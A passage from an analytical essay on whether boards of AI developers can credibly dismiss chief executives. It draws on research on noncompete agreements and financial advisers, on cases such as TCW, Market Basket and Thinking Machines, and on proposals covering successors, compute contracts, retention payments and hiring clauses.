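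Even companies in California used them. Williams showed the workshop a two-year agreement between DirecTV, which was then based there, and its chief executive. It specified New York law, but Williams said a California court would apply California law instead.

The agreements also cost companies money. Kini and colleagues found that chief executives were paid more if their noncompete agreements were easier to enforce, apparently to compensate for a riskier job. Kim (2022), in *CEO Bargaining Power and Compensation*, found that pay also rose when state courts dropped the inevitable disclosure doctrine, making it easier for chief executives to leave. Under that doctrine, a court can stop someone from joining a competitor on the ground that he would inevitably use his old employer's secrets there.

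These results are compatible because an executive can ask for more money before he signs a noncompete agreement, while the doctrine can apply without his agreement and so gives him no chance to ask for anything in return. When a court abandons the doctrine, his outside options improve and he can use them to bargain for a raise. In Kim's study, the effect was strongest where the change most improved executives' chances of moving.

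### Financial advisers and their clients

These studies are about performance, whereas a board like OpenAI's would mainly want to dismiss someone for misconduct. Research on American financial advisers is closer to the board's problem. Clients often trust their adviser more than the adviser's firm, so an adviser who leaves can take much of the business along.

In August 2004 the brokerage firms Smith Barney, Merrill Lynch and UBS agreed not to sue advisers who moved between them and took their client lists. More than 1,500 firms later joined this agreement, the Broker Protocol. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021), in *Unlocking clients*, estimated that advisers who moved between member firms took about 40% of their clients' assets with them.

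Gurun and colleagues also examined whether advisers who committed misconduct were more likely to lose their jobs, using about 5.9 million yearly observations. In a typical year, just under 3% of advisers lost their jobs involuntarily. Misconduct raised the risk by about half a percentage point, a relative increase of roughly 15%. At firms with at least 100 advisers, the relative increase was about 23%. After a firm joined the protocol, misconduct no longer raised the risk of job loss.

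Misconduct became about 40% more common, from a low base of roughly five advisers in a thousand each year. The increase was clear when the researchers compared advisers with their own earlier records, but weaker when they compared advisers within the same firm and county. The increase was also larger at small firms. Gurun and colleagues suggest that small firms are more reluctant to discipline an adviser because his clients make up more of the firm's assets.

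They had no direct record of who had been fired, so they counted a departure as forced if the adviser then spent at least 90 days out of work. This misses fired advisers who found a new job sooner, and advisers who can bring clients along may be more likely to do so. Some of the apparent leniency could therefore reflect faster rehiring rather than fewer dismissals. Faster rehiring has a similar effect for the adviser, because it makes dismissal less of a punishment.

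Firms also chose whether to join the protocol, and some seem to have joined to poach advisers. The researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms and for changes in the local economy, but a firm that was about to start hiring aggressively might have become more tolerant even if it hadn't joined.

Clifford and Gerken (2021) studied the same agreement and viewed it more favorably. Gerken said that investors' complaints about advisers fell after firms joined, and that advisers put more effort into their own skills, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker protocol is good for firms and clients, study finds*. The studies disagree partly because Clifford and Gerken included complaints that clients had withdrawn or that the adviser had been cleared of, as Gurun and colleagues point out. When Gurun and colleagues counted all complaints, they found no significant change. Their own measure is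 better suited to studying discipline, because a firm has no reason to fire someone over a groundless complaint.

In states that, like California, did not enforce noncompete agreements, they found no detectable effect of misconduct on an adviser's chance of losing his job, whether or not his firm had joined the protocol. But the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in other states.

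Academic journals have a similar problem, because a publisher owns the title but the editors can resign together and start a competing journal. *Owning What Can Quit* (2026) models a publisher that announces a general rule, such as a limit on how long chief editors may serve, but keeps discretion over when to apply it. The publisher applies the rule only where the editors' threat to leave is weak. Part of a journal's reputation attaches to its editor, and that part grows the longer the editor serves, so the longest-serving editors, whom a term limit is meant to replace, become the least likely to be replaced.

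### The benefits of being able to leave

An executive who can't easily find another job may become too cautious. Çolak and Korkeamäki (2021), in *CEO mobility and corporate policy risk*, built an index of how risky a company's policies are, based on its investment, debt, diversification and cash. They also used characteristics such as age, time in the post and past moves to estimate each chief executive's ability and willingness to change jobs.

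Companies took modestly more risk when their chief executives were more mobile. An increase of one standard deviation in mobility was associated with an increase of at most 0.07 standard deviations in risk. More mobile chief executives also tended to run more valuable companies.

To test whether mobility was the cause, Çolak and Korkeamäki looked at nine states that made noncompete agreements easier to enforce between 1993 and 2011 and three that made them harder to enforce. Across 13,825 yearly observations of companies, the companies' policies became less risky after enforcement tightened. When they compared each company with itself over time, the effect was again small, about the same size as the effect of the company's stock return.

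In Hanken School of Economics' *CEOs having other job opportunities might be good for the company*, Çolak advised boards to "let your CEO know that he or she is free", so that the CEO would take more risks on productive projects.

A poor outside option can also lead an executive to resist a takeover that would benefit shareholders. *Non-Compete Agreements and the Market for Corporate Control* reports that when states tightened enforcement of non-competes, companies made fewer takeovers within their own industry, and the bids that did occur were more often hostile and less likely to succeed. Managers who would struggle to find another job in the industry had more reason to fight a buyer who might replace them.

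Restrictions can also weaken the incentives of the people just below the chief executive, who may work hard partly to get a better job elsewhere. Feng, De Cesari and Stathopoulos, in *Outside Employment Opportunities and Tournament Incentives*, found that companies responded to stricter enforcement by widening the pay gap between the chief executive and his deputies by about $840,000. They interpret this as a way to make promotion more attractive once outside jobs were harder to get.

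Noncompete agreements that are easier to enforce also seem to reduce innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that companies spent more on research but produced fewer patents when the agreements were easier to enforce.

So a restriction that makes dismissal more effective can also make executives timid, entrench them against takeovers and slow research. Shareholders have reason to care about all of these drawbacks. But a mission board whose purpose is to keep a company from developing AI recklessly may want a chief executive who takes fewer risks because he fears losing his job. The evidence that outside options encourage risk-taking gives such a board another reason for concern, though it is good news for an investor with a diversified portfolio.

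### How far the results apply to AI developers

Most chief executives in these studies had much weaker outside options than Altman, whom several of the world's largest companies would have hired within a weekend. Çolak and Korkeamäki searched 26,196 yearly observations for chief executives who moved to a better-paid executive job at another company, and could confirm only 73. Most of the other apparent moves turned out to be mergers or restructurings.

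The effects may not keep growing at that extreme. Çolak and Korkeamäki found that executives' risk-taking rose with their mobility when mobility was low, but fell with it when mobility was high. Nobody has a comparable estimate for dismissals.

A noncompete agreement restrains one person at a time, and the research on chief executives measures what a board fears from one person's departure. That research is little help in understanding a joint departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened. Financial advisers are a closer match to the OpenAI case because they take clients with them, but losing even an adviser with a large following rarely threatens a firm's existence.

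Feng and colleagues identified nine states that tightened enforcement between 1993 and 2018 and six that loosened it. They found that loosening had weak and unreliable effects on pay, and companies in the states that loosened were already following a different trend before the change. The evidence therefore mostly shows what happens when executives lose an outside option, and does not establish that gaining one has an equal and opposite effect.

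Still, the main finding probably applies more strongly to AI developers. Lin and colleagues found that boards responded most strongly where competitors were likely to poach, and few industries poach as openly as AI. If an ordinary board hesitates to fire a chief executive who might take some trade secrets to a competitor, a board whose chief executive might take most of the researchers has more reason to hesitate. We can't tell how much more from the statistics, so it helps to look at individual companies where a dismissed leader had somewhere to go or a large following.

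### TCW and Jeffrey Gundlach

TCW, an investment firm in Los Angeles, dismissed its chief investment officer, Jeffrey Gundlach, on December 4, 2009. His group managed more than half of the firm's roughly $110 billion in client assets.

TCW had prepared for Gundlach's absence. On the day it dismissed him, it announced that it was buying Metropolitan West Asset Management, another Los Angeles bond specialist, and gave his funds to that firm's managers. Clients who wanted to stay with TCW therefore had an experienced team to manage their money.

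Gundlach founded a competitor, DoubleLine, within weeks. More than 40 of his former colleagues joined him, and the investment firm Oaktree Capital bought a stake. TCW could not keep any of them out of the business under California law, and many clients moved their money.

TCW sued in January 2010, accusing Gundlach and several colleagues of taking confidential data and planning the new firm while TCW still employed them. In September 2011 a jury found that Gundlach had breached his duty to TCW and misused trade secrets. It awarded TCW no damages for the breach, but awarded Gundlach and three colleagues $66.7 million in unpaid compensation. The two sides settled a few months later.

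TCW removed Gundlach and stayed in business, but the dismissal did not work as a punishment, since his new firm, DoubleLine, grew to manage more than $100 billion. Maurice Saatchi's dismissal 15 years earlier had ended in much the same way, although his old agency, unlike TCW, had no replacement team ready.

### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees in June 2014. Relatives of its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, controlled the board, which dismissed him on June 23 and replaced him with two executives from outside the company.

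Employees had no union, but they organised a revolt in his support. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering goods in July, and the shelves emptied. Many customers boycotted the stores, and some taped receipts from other supermarkets to the windows. The new executives dismissed several organisers, but this did not restart deliveries.

The revolt ended on August 27, when Demoulas and his sisters agreed to pay more than $1.5 billion for the 50.5% stake held by the other side of the family. He went back to running the company.

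The employees defeated the board by refusing to work for it while staying nominally employed. They did not offer to follow Demoulas to another company, and 25,000 people could hardly have done so. A supermarket is especially vulnerable to this kind of refusal because fresh food spoils and customers can shop elsewhere the same day. OpenAI's existing models, by contrast, could have kept running for some time without most of the researchers.

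Ownership also weakened the board in 2014. The relatives who had dismissed Demoulas owned a company that was losing value every day, and he was willing to buy them out. OpenAI's directors had no shares to sell and could end their crisis only by giving up their seats.

Eleven years later Demoulas was in conflict with the sisters who had helped him buy the company. They owned about 60% of it and he owned about 28%. On May 28, 2025, the board put him on leave, along with two of his children and several other executives. It accused him of resisting its oversight and of planning another work stoppage, which he denied. After mediation failed, the board dismissed him on September 9 and asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm that it had acted lawfully.

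This time some employees and customers protested, but the stores stayed open and stocked. The board had temporarily put the chief financial officer, Donald Mulligan, in charge, so employees were dealing with someone they already knew. Before dismissing Demoulas, it had also removed many of the people who might have led a work stoppage.

The change in ownership probably mattered too. In 2014 employees could hope that Demoulas would buy out his opponents, as he eventually did. In 2025 his opponents held a clear majority, and unless those opponents wanted to sell, a stoppage would mainly have damaged the employees' own workplace. The leader was the same and the workforce much the same, but the company came to a halt only in 2014, which suggests that loyalty to a leader is only part of what makes staff act.

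### Thinking Machines Lab and Barret Zoph

On January 14, 2026, Mira Murati announced that Thinking Machines Lab had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its co-founder and chief technology officer. She replaced him with Soumith Chintala, who already worked at the company and had helped create the widely used AI software PyTorch.

About an hour later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher there, were going with him. Simo said the move had been in the works for several weeks. If so, Zoph had a firm to go to before he lost his job, and he left as much by choice as by dismissal.

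Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagreed about Zoph's conduct. Wired reported an allegation from a source close to Thinking Machines that he had shared confidential information with competitors, but could not verify it. Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company did not share Murati's concerns about him.

Whoever was right, the episode shows that an accusation may do little harm to someone a competitor wants to hire. OpenAI had decided to hire Zoph before the public heard of the dismissal, and it knew him well and had its own reasons to believe him.

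Thinking Machines survived Zoph's dismissal. Murati stayed in charge, with a successor for Zoph already in place, and the company later released its first model. It also kept losing staff, though it is hard to say how many would have stayed if Zoph had.

### Elon Musk's position at Tesla

An executive can also use an outside option while he still has his job. In January 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. Otherwise, he said, "I would prefer to build products outside of Tesla." He owned about 13% of the company at the time and had founded an AI company, xAI, the year before.

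Tesla's board moved towards Musk's demand. In August 2025 it granted him 96 million shares, worth about $29 billion, and said it wanted to keep him. In November shareholders approved a further award that could be worth up to $1 trillion and bring his stake to around 25% if Tesla met ambitious targets. Robyn Denholm, the board's chair, had warned shareholders that Tesla could lose Musk if they voted it down.

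The board made these awards partly because of Musk's threat and partly to make up for pay he lost when a Delaware judge struck down his 2018 pay package in January 2024. Denholm used the risk of his departure as an argument for the awards, and xAI made that risk easy to believe. His outside option affected what Tesla's directors did without their having to consider dismissing him.

### Differences between the cases

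| Case | Destination | Followers | Successor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCW, 2009 | A new firm, DoubleLine | More than 40 colleagues | A complete team, announced the same day | TCW survived but faced a strong new competitor |
| Market Basket, 2014 | None | Staff stopped work and customers stayed away | Two executives from outside | Demoulas returned after a buyout |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Microsoft | 747 of 770 employees threatened to leave | Murati, then Shear | The board reversed the dismissal within five days |
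| Market Basket, 2025 | None | Protests but no general stoppage | The chief financial officer | Stores kept running |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | OpenAI | Two colleagues immediately | Chintala, already at the company | The company continued but lost more staff |

Having another firm to go to does not seem to determine whether a dismissal lasts, and it matters more to the dismissed person than to the organisation. Gundlach and Zoph both had somewhere to go, and their employers carried on without them. Demoulas had nowhere to go in 2014 and still got his job back.

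Whether the remaining staff can and will run the organisation seems to matter more. TCW could manage without 40 people because it had bought a team that did the same work. Market Basket in 2025 and Thinking Machines in 2026 each had a successor from inside the company, and most employees kept working. In the two cases where the board gave in, nearly the whole operation had stopped or was about to, and few staff supported the replacements.

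TCW's method would be difficult for an AI developer to copy. Many firms manage bonds, and one of them, Metropolitan West, was for sale, but very few teams can train a leading AI model. TCW had agreed to buy Metropolitan West by the day it dismissed Gundlach, whereas OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, one of those few AI teams, only after they had dismissed Altman. TCW also didn't need the consent of a business partner with an interest in the outcome.

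Owners' support also mattered. The majority of shareholders backed the Market Basket board in both years, but in 2014 they were willing to sell. Murati was a founder who had chosen most of her own staff. OpenAI's four directors had no owners to back them, and the investors funding the company wanted Altman to return.

These comparisons rest on a handful of cases that are well known because something dramatic happened. A dismissal in which the executive leaves quietly and no one follows rarely makes the news, so these cases make dismissing a popular leader look more dangerous than it usually is. But the sample also leaves out every board that wanted to dismiss someone and decided against it because of what might happen. If boards behave like the publisher in *Owning What Can Quit*, those are the cases in which the executive's outside option was strongest.

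## What a board can do to make dismissal workable

An AI developer's board probably cannot buy a replacement team the way TCW did, so it has to strengthen its position in other ways, mostly before it considers dismissing anyone.

A board can try to change any of the four values in the illustration: *f*, the share of capability that leaves; *q*, the organisation's value under a successor with the whole team; *d*, the value of the team's work at the destination firm; and *k*, the value of keeping the incumbent. With the original figures of *q* = 1, *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, the organisation could lose up to half its capability before dismissal became worse than keeping the incumbent.

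### Preparation

Having a successor ready raises *q*. If a stranger recruited over a weekend were worth 0.7 and an insider whom the staff already trust were worth 0.9, the board could tolerate losing 20% of its capability with the stranger and 43% with the insider. The insider would probably also persuade more people to stay, which lowers *f*.

The board could choose two possible successors every year and meet them without the chief executive. If it does this routinely, the meetings won't signal that a dismissal is coming. But a chief executive who knows who might replace him can sideline them. The plan also fails if the chosen successor won't defend the board's decision, as happened with Murati. Directors could ask candidates in general terms whether they would serve after a dismissal they hadn't been consulted about.

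Evidence the board can show staff also lowers *f* and may make other companies warier of hiring the executive. Directors could record each incident in the minutes when it happens and raise it with the chief executive in writing, which would give them a dated account that didn't depend on one director's secret memo. But written records can leak or end up in a lawsuit, and raising incidents in writing warns the executive that the board is building a case. The records may also do little to persuade employees who care mainly about their equity.

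Partners are harder to prepare, because a partner who hears about a dismissal early may tell the executive. The board could agree on a procedure with the partner while nobody's job is in question. They would choose which director calls the partner's chief executive, and the partner would promise to make no job offers for a week, which would have covered the whole crisis of 2023.

A California court might refuse to enforce even a short pause on hiring, though a partner could choose to honour it to protect the relationship. Khosla and Salesforce would still have been free to make offers. The pause would have lowered *f* mainly by delaying the one offer that could keep nearly everyone together.

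### Sanctions short of dismissal

A smaller penalty can deter an executive better than dismissal if he believes the board will use it. In the earlier example, his job was worth 100 to him and his outside option 90, and a 10% chance of dismissal gave an expected penalty of only 1. If the board could instead take away something worth 8 to him, such as his board seat or his sole authority to approve product launches, and would do so after 80% of breaches, the expected penalty would be 6.4.

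The board can't go much further than this. If a sanction reduced the job's value to the executive by more than 10, the job would be worth less to him than his outside option, and he would leave.

Such sanctions raise *k*, because an incumbent under closer oversight serves the mission better. OpenAI's directors obtained two of them in the final settlement, in which Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation. They had enough votes to impose both without dismissing him as chief executive, although he might have resigned in response.

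Paid leave is a stronger measure. Market Basket's board put Demoulas on leave more than three months before it dismissed him in 2025. The leave gave the company time to operate under someone else and showed the directors, before their final decision, how many employees would stop work.

Leave also has a legal advantage. An executive on leave is normally still an officer, so he may not freely recruit the company's staff for a competitor, whereas Altman could after his dismissal. But the executive can end this restriction by resigning, and months of leave give him time to rally support.

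### Making leaders replaceable

A successor will struggle if the company's important relationships and knowledge belong to the person who has just left. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, describes two stages in a start-up's growth. The founder first builds something unusual, which makes her and her closest colleagues hard to replace. In the second stage, standardisation, she hands product development, marketing, personnel and finance to separate managers and sets up systems that a newcomer could use. Her investors can credibly threaten to replace her only after this second stage.

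In Rajan's model, a founder whom nobody could replace splits the surplus evenly with her investors. If a replacement could produce 60% as much, she keeps 20%. The outside-option experiment by Binmore and his co-authors casts doubt on this division. Under a model based on credible threats, she would keep 40%. In both models, she loses bargaining power as she becomes easier to replace.

Founders therefore have a reason to delay standardisation. Rajan shows that a founder will standardise less than her investors want. She will do more if she owns more of the company, because her shares will sell for more once other people can run it. Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI, so on this reasoning he had little financial incentive to make himself replaceable.

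Venture capitalists deal with the problem by tying their money to steps they can check, such as hiring a chief operating officer or turning a unit into an independent division. A founder who fails to take these steps can lose shares or control. A mission board could tie its approval of budgets or pay to similar steps.

A board could also divide the company's outside relationships among several people. The finance chief could deal with investors, another executive could negotiate for compute, and the board's chair could meet the largest partner's chief executive several times a year. Altman and Nadella texted each other throughout the crisis, but the directors seem to have had no comparable relationship with anyone at Microsoft.

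Executives may resist this. Chicago Booth reports that banks often faced "subtle sabotage" when they forced loan officers to share their clients with colleagues, and that shrewder banks first negotiated with the officers over who owned the relationship. A board might likewise have to offer executives something in return for their cooperation. Rajan adds that standardisation can make a company less flexible, and that too much of it removes the rewards that encourage employees to innovate. Both are serious drawbacks for a research company.

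Dividing the founder's work among several people doesn't help if they would all leave with him. In 2023 OpenAI already had a chief operating officer, a chief technology officer and a president. The president resigned on the first day, and the other two later signed the staff's letter.

Rajan argues that a company's assets must be hard to replace even when its managers are not, because otherwise the managers can walk out with the employees and leave "a shell of a company behind". OpenAI's models were hard to replace almost anywhere but Microsoft, which had a licence to them.

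AI may make researchers easier to replace. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its models "increasingly perform our research". If models do more of the work, a company keeps more of its capability when people resign, which lowers *f*. But a small departing team could also achieve more with another company's models. Anthropic listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business, so it evidently still depends on him a good deal.

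### Compute that outlasts the chief executive

A successor also needs compute, and a supplier can withhold whatever it has not promised. A board could contract for all the compute the company relies on, with a term that stops the supplier from ending, slowing or repricing the service because the company has changed its chief executive. Any outside technology the company relies on needs similar protection. These terms raise *q*. They may also lower *f*, because researchers have less reason to leave a company that can still train models.

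The supplier will want firm payments in return. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that owes that much must keep paying even if a dismissal drives away its customers, so its directors may become more reluctant to dismiss an executive.

Using several suppliers reduces the power of each. The investment firm InterCapital describes three of Anthropic's agreements: one with Amazon, one with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and one with Elon Musk's SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. None of these suppliers could cut off all of Anthropic's compute on its own.

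But the SpaceX contract lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, which may be too little time to replace the capacity. The three suppliers use different chips, and moving work from one to another takes engineers who understand both suppliers' chips. Those engineers may be among the people who have just resigned. Each supplier is also a firm that the dismissed executive and departing staff could join.

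Most of Anthropic's strategic partners will hold shares without ordinary voting rights, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they will not vote in board elections. This arrangement would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because Microsoft had no vote in 2023 either.

### Paying staff to stay

Retention payments are meant to lower *f*. In the earlier invented example of an employee's choice, with the tender offer in doubt and Microsoft matching her pay, suppose the board promises everyone who stays for a year after a dismissal a payment worth 20 on the same scale.

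| Arrangement | Share of colleagues she must expect to leave before she does |
|---|---|
| No payment | 22% |
| Payment in equity, worthless if everyone else leaves | 36% |
| Tender offer guaranteed, no other payment | 36% |
| Payment in cash | 44% |
| Cash payment and guaranteed tender offer | 55% |
| Cash payment, but the destination firm raises its offer by 20 | 22% |

Cash is better than equity for retaining staff after a dismissal because it keeps its value when other people leave. Equity loses value as they leave, which is when the board most needs it to retain the rest.

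The guarantee would require investors to complete a tender offer even if the company changed its chief executive. In return, they would probably pay less for the shares or demand exceptions for misconduct. But it would remove one of the main reasons for OpenAI's employees to want Altman back.

The main drawback of cash is its cost. Even a tenth of the estimated value of OpenAI staff's equity in 2023 was $2.5 billion. A destination firm as rich as Microsoft could also cancel the effect by matching the offer, as the last row shows.

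### A clause borrowed from investment funds

Investment fund contracts already cover the loss of important people. JD Supra's *How Do Fund Sponsors Resolve a Key Person Event?* explains that a key-person event occurs when an agreed number of senior managers stop working on a fund. The fund then stops making new investments and usually needs a vote of its investors or their committee to resume.

ILPA, an association of fund investors, recommends that the suspension start automatically and become permanent within 180 days unless a supermajority of investors votes to lift it. The managers' own holdings should not count in that vote. ILPA also says the clause should name the people who determine the fund's results, who may not be its founders.

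Actual terms vary. Private Funds CFO (2015) describes a Platinum Equity fund whose terms stopped investing automatically and let it resume only with the consent of the manager and two-thirds of investors by value. Most managers prefer terms under which investing stops only if investors vote to stop it. The data firm Preqin found that suspensions lasted about 170 days on average in private equity funds and 141 in real estate funds.

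A mission board would weaken its position by directly copying a clause that lets a funder stop funding the organization when a particular executive leaves. If Microsoft had held that right over Altman's departure, the directors would have risked OpenAI's funding by dismissing him. A board should resist any such clause, or at least exclude dismissals from it.

Some features of these clauses are still useful, particularly the automatic start and a trigger that both sides can count. A board could use them to make mass hiring expensive for a partner. Here is an invented example:

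> If the Partner hires more than 5% of the Company's research staff within 180 days after the Company dismisses its chief executive, the Partner may not use the Company's technology to train new models for the following 24 months. The Partner may continue to sell its existing products.

Suppose the company has 400 researchers. The partner can hire 20 of them without consequence, but if it hires one more, it loses the right to build on the company's models for two years. The partner's existing customers keep their services, because a clause that threatened those services would give the partner a good reason to oppose the dismissal.

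The clause lowers *f* by making the destination firm less attractive. Under such a clause, Altman's team might have lost about as much time at Microsoft as at a new company, although Microsoft would have given it far more compute.

The clause's effect on *d* depends on what the directors expect the team to do. If they think its work would harm the mission, so that *d* is −0.2, slowing it down might bring *d* up to zero. The board could then lose up to 40% of its capability, instead of 33%, before dismissal became worse than keeping the executive. If they think the work would do some good at the destination firm, the clause would reduce that benefit.

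The partner would want something in exchange, such as a larger share of revenue. OpenAI would also find it hard to add the clause now, because Microsoft's rights to its models already run through 2032. A California court might also treat the clause as a no-hire covenant and refuse to enforce it.

The partner could also get around the clause by funding a new company led by the dismissed executive, letting that company hire the researchers, and selling it compute. The board could extend the clause to companies that the partner finances, but the two sides would then argue over how large an investment must be to count. The partner could also hire the 20 best researchers at once and wait six months for the others. Or it might ignore the restriction and leave the original company to prove that a new model relied on the old methods.

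The biggest weakness is that the company can waive the clause. Microsoft's offer affected OpenAI's directors before anyone from OpenAI had started work at Microsoft, so nothing would yet have triggered the restriction. A new board that wanted good relations with Microsoft could then have waived it. The directors could reduce this risk by requiring an independent trustee's consent to any waiver. Even so, the partner could announce its job offers and wait to see whether the board gave in first.

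### Duties that bind the company under any leader

Some commitments don't depend on a board's ability to dismiss anyone. OpenAI made an agreement with state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. If a company breaks such an agreement, an attorney general can take it to court no matter who is in charge, and without the staff's support. Such an agreement raises *k* because it gives the incumbent less freedom to depart from the mission.

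An attorney general may be slow to act, though, and can agree to weaken the terms. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to have the agreement modified should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

Hiring OpenAI's researchers would not normally bind Microsoft to the agreement either, because the promises in it are OpenAI's. That might change if Microsoft bought the business itself, or if a court found that Microsoft was knowingly helping OpenAI evade an order. Otherwise, an attorney general who pressed OpenAI too hard could face the same problem as the board, because the executive and his colleagues could continue the same work at a company outside the agreement.

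A law covering every company that trains powerful models would work better, because Microsoft and Google would already have to obey it. A new company might escape it for a while if the law applied only above a certain size, and a team could also move abroad.

Such a law would raise *d* as well as *k*. Suppose it raised *k* from 0.6 to 0.75 and *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, with *q* still at 1. Dismissal would still help the mission only if less than half the capability left, but a mistake would do less harm. If 97% of the capability left, the mission would be about 0.24 worse off than if the board had kept the incumbent, compared with 0.38 without the law. The board would also have less reason to dismiss him.

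### The case for letting people leave

All of these measures assume that the board is right to dismiss the executive. Suppose the directors value the organisation at 1 under a successor, but its true value would be 0.5. If 30% of the capability leaves, they think the dismissal is worth 0.76. It is really worth 0.41, so they should have kept the incumbent, under whom the value was 0.6. Even a perfect retention scheme would leave the mission with only 0.5. The staff's freedom to leave gives them a way to make the board reconsider.

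The freedom to leave is an imperfect check on a board, because staff with as much money at stake as OpenAI's may threaten to leave even when the board is right. But a contract that prevented anyone from leaving would protect the board's decision whether or not it was sound.

Staff could instead have a formal say. Anthropic plans to give employees shares that carry votes on certain limited matters. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement lets employees oppose a decision without threatening to resign, but it could also make a popular founder harder to remove.

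People also leave because they think their employer is acting dangerously. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making AI more capable, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that others had issued similar warnings on leaving AI companies, but this time key employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing toward catastrophe. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR, which independently evaluates AI companies' systems. His essay *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety.

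On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who care about safety to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have much more information and resources than the public. But he wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

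Large retention payments would make that choice more expensive, because a researcher who left to join METR would lose the same money as one who followed a dismissed executive to Microsoft. Companies can make leaving harder still by tying vested equity to a promise of silence, as Kokotajlo said OpenAI did. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on interviews with eight former employees of leading AI companies, mentions a similar condition.

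A board could avoid some of this harm by letting people keep their retention payments if they leave for a regulator, a university or an independent evaluator, and by never making payment depend on silence. The invented clause about mass hiring is less of a problem, because it applies only when one partner hires many people soon after a dismissal. Coxon and Benton could have left under it without affecting their employer's contracts.

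If the employees who care most about safety follow Bengio's advice and leave, those who remain may be more loyal to the chief executive or more interested in their equity. A mission board would then have fewer allies inside the company if it tried to dismiss him over a safety issue. Bengio could reply that such allies have achieved too little so far, and in November 2023 they were certainly too few to keep OpenAI running.

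Free movement also helps new ideas spread. Johnson and colleagues found that when an American state made noncompete agreements easier to enforce, the number of patents there, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 16–18% on average. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. High-quality patents fell by at least as much as others, so the decline wasn't limited to trivial ones. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) also found a larger effect on the most novel patents. An article in ProMarket reports that companies' patents fell by about 14% within five years.

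To check whether inventors had merely moved their work to other states, Johnson and colleagues estimated what would happen if every state tightened enforcement by a typical amount. Patenting in the average field of technology would fall by 23%, slightly more than the effect they found within a single state. Fields in which inventors changed jobs much less often after enforcement tightened also lost the most patents. The effect was twice as large for patents that drew on other companies' work, which suggests that people take useful knowledge with them when they change jobs.

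A mission board that wants AI to develop more slowly might not mind fewer inventions. But safety techniques also spread when researchers change jobs, and restrictions on movement would slow that spread too. The studies cover agreements that can bind any employee who wants to join a competitor. A clause that penalises only a partner's mass hiring after a dismissal would affect far fewer moves and probably do much less damage to research.
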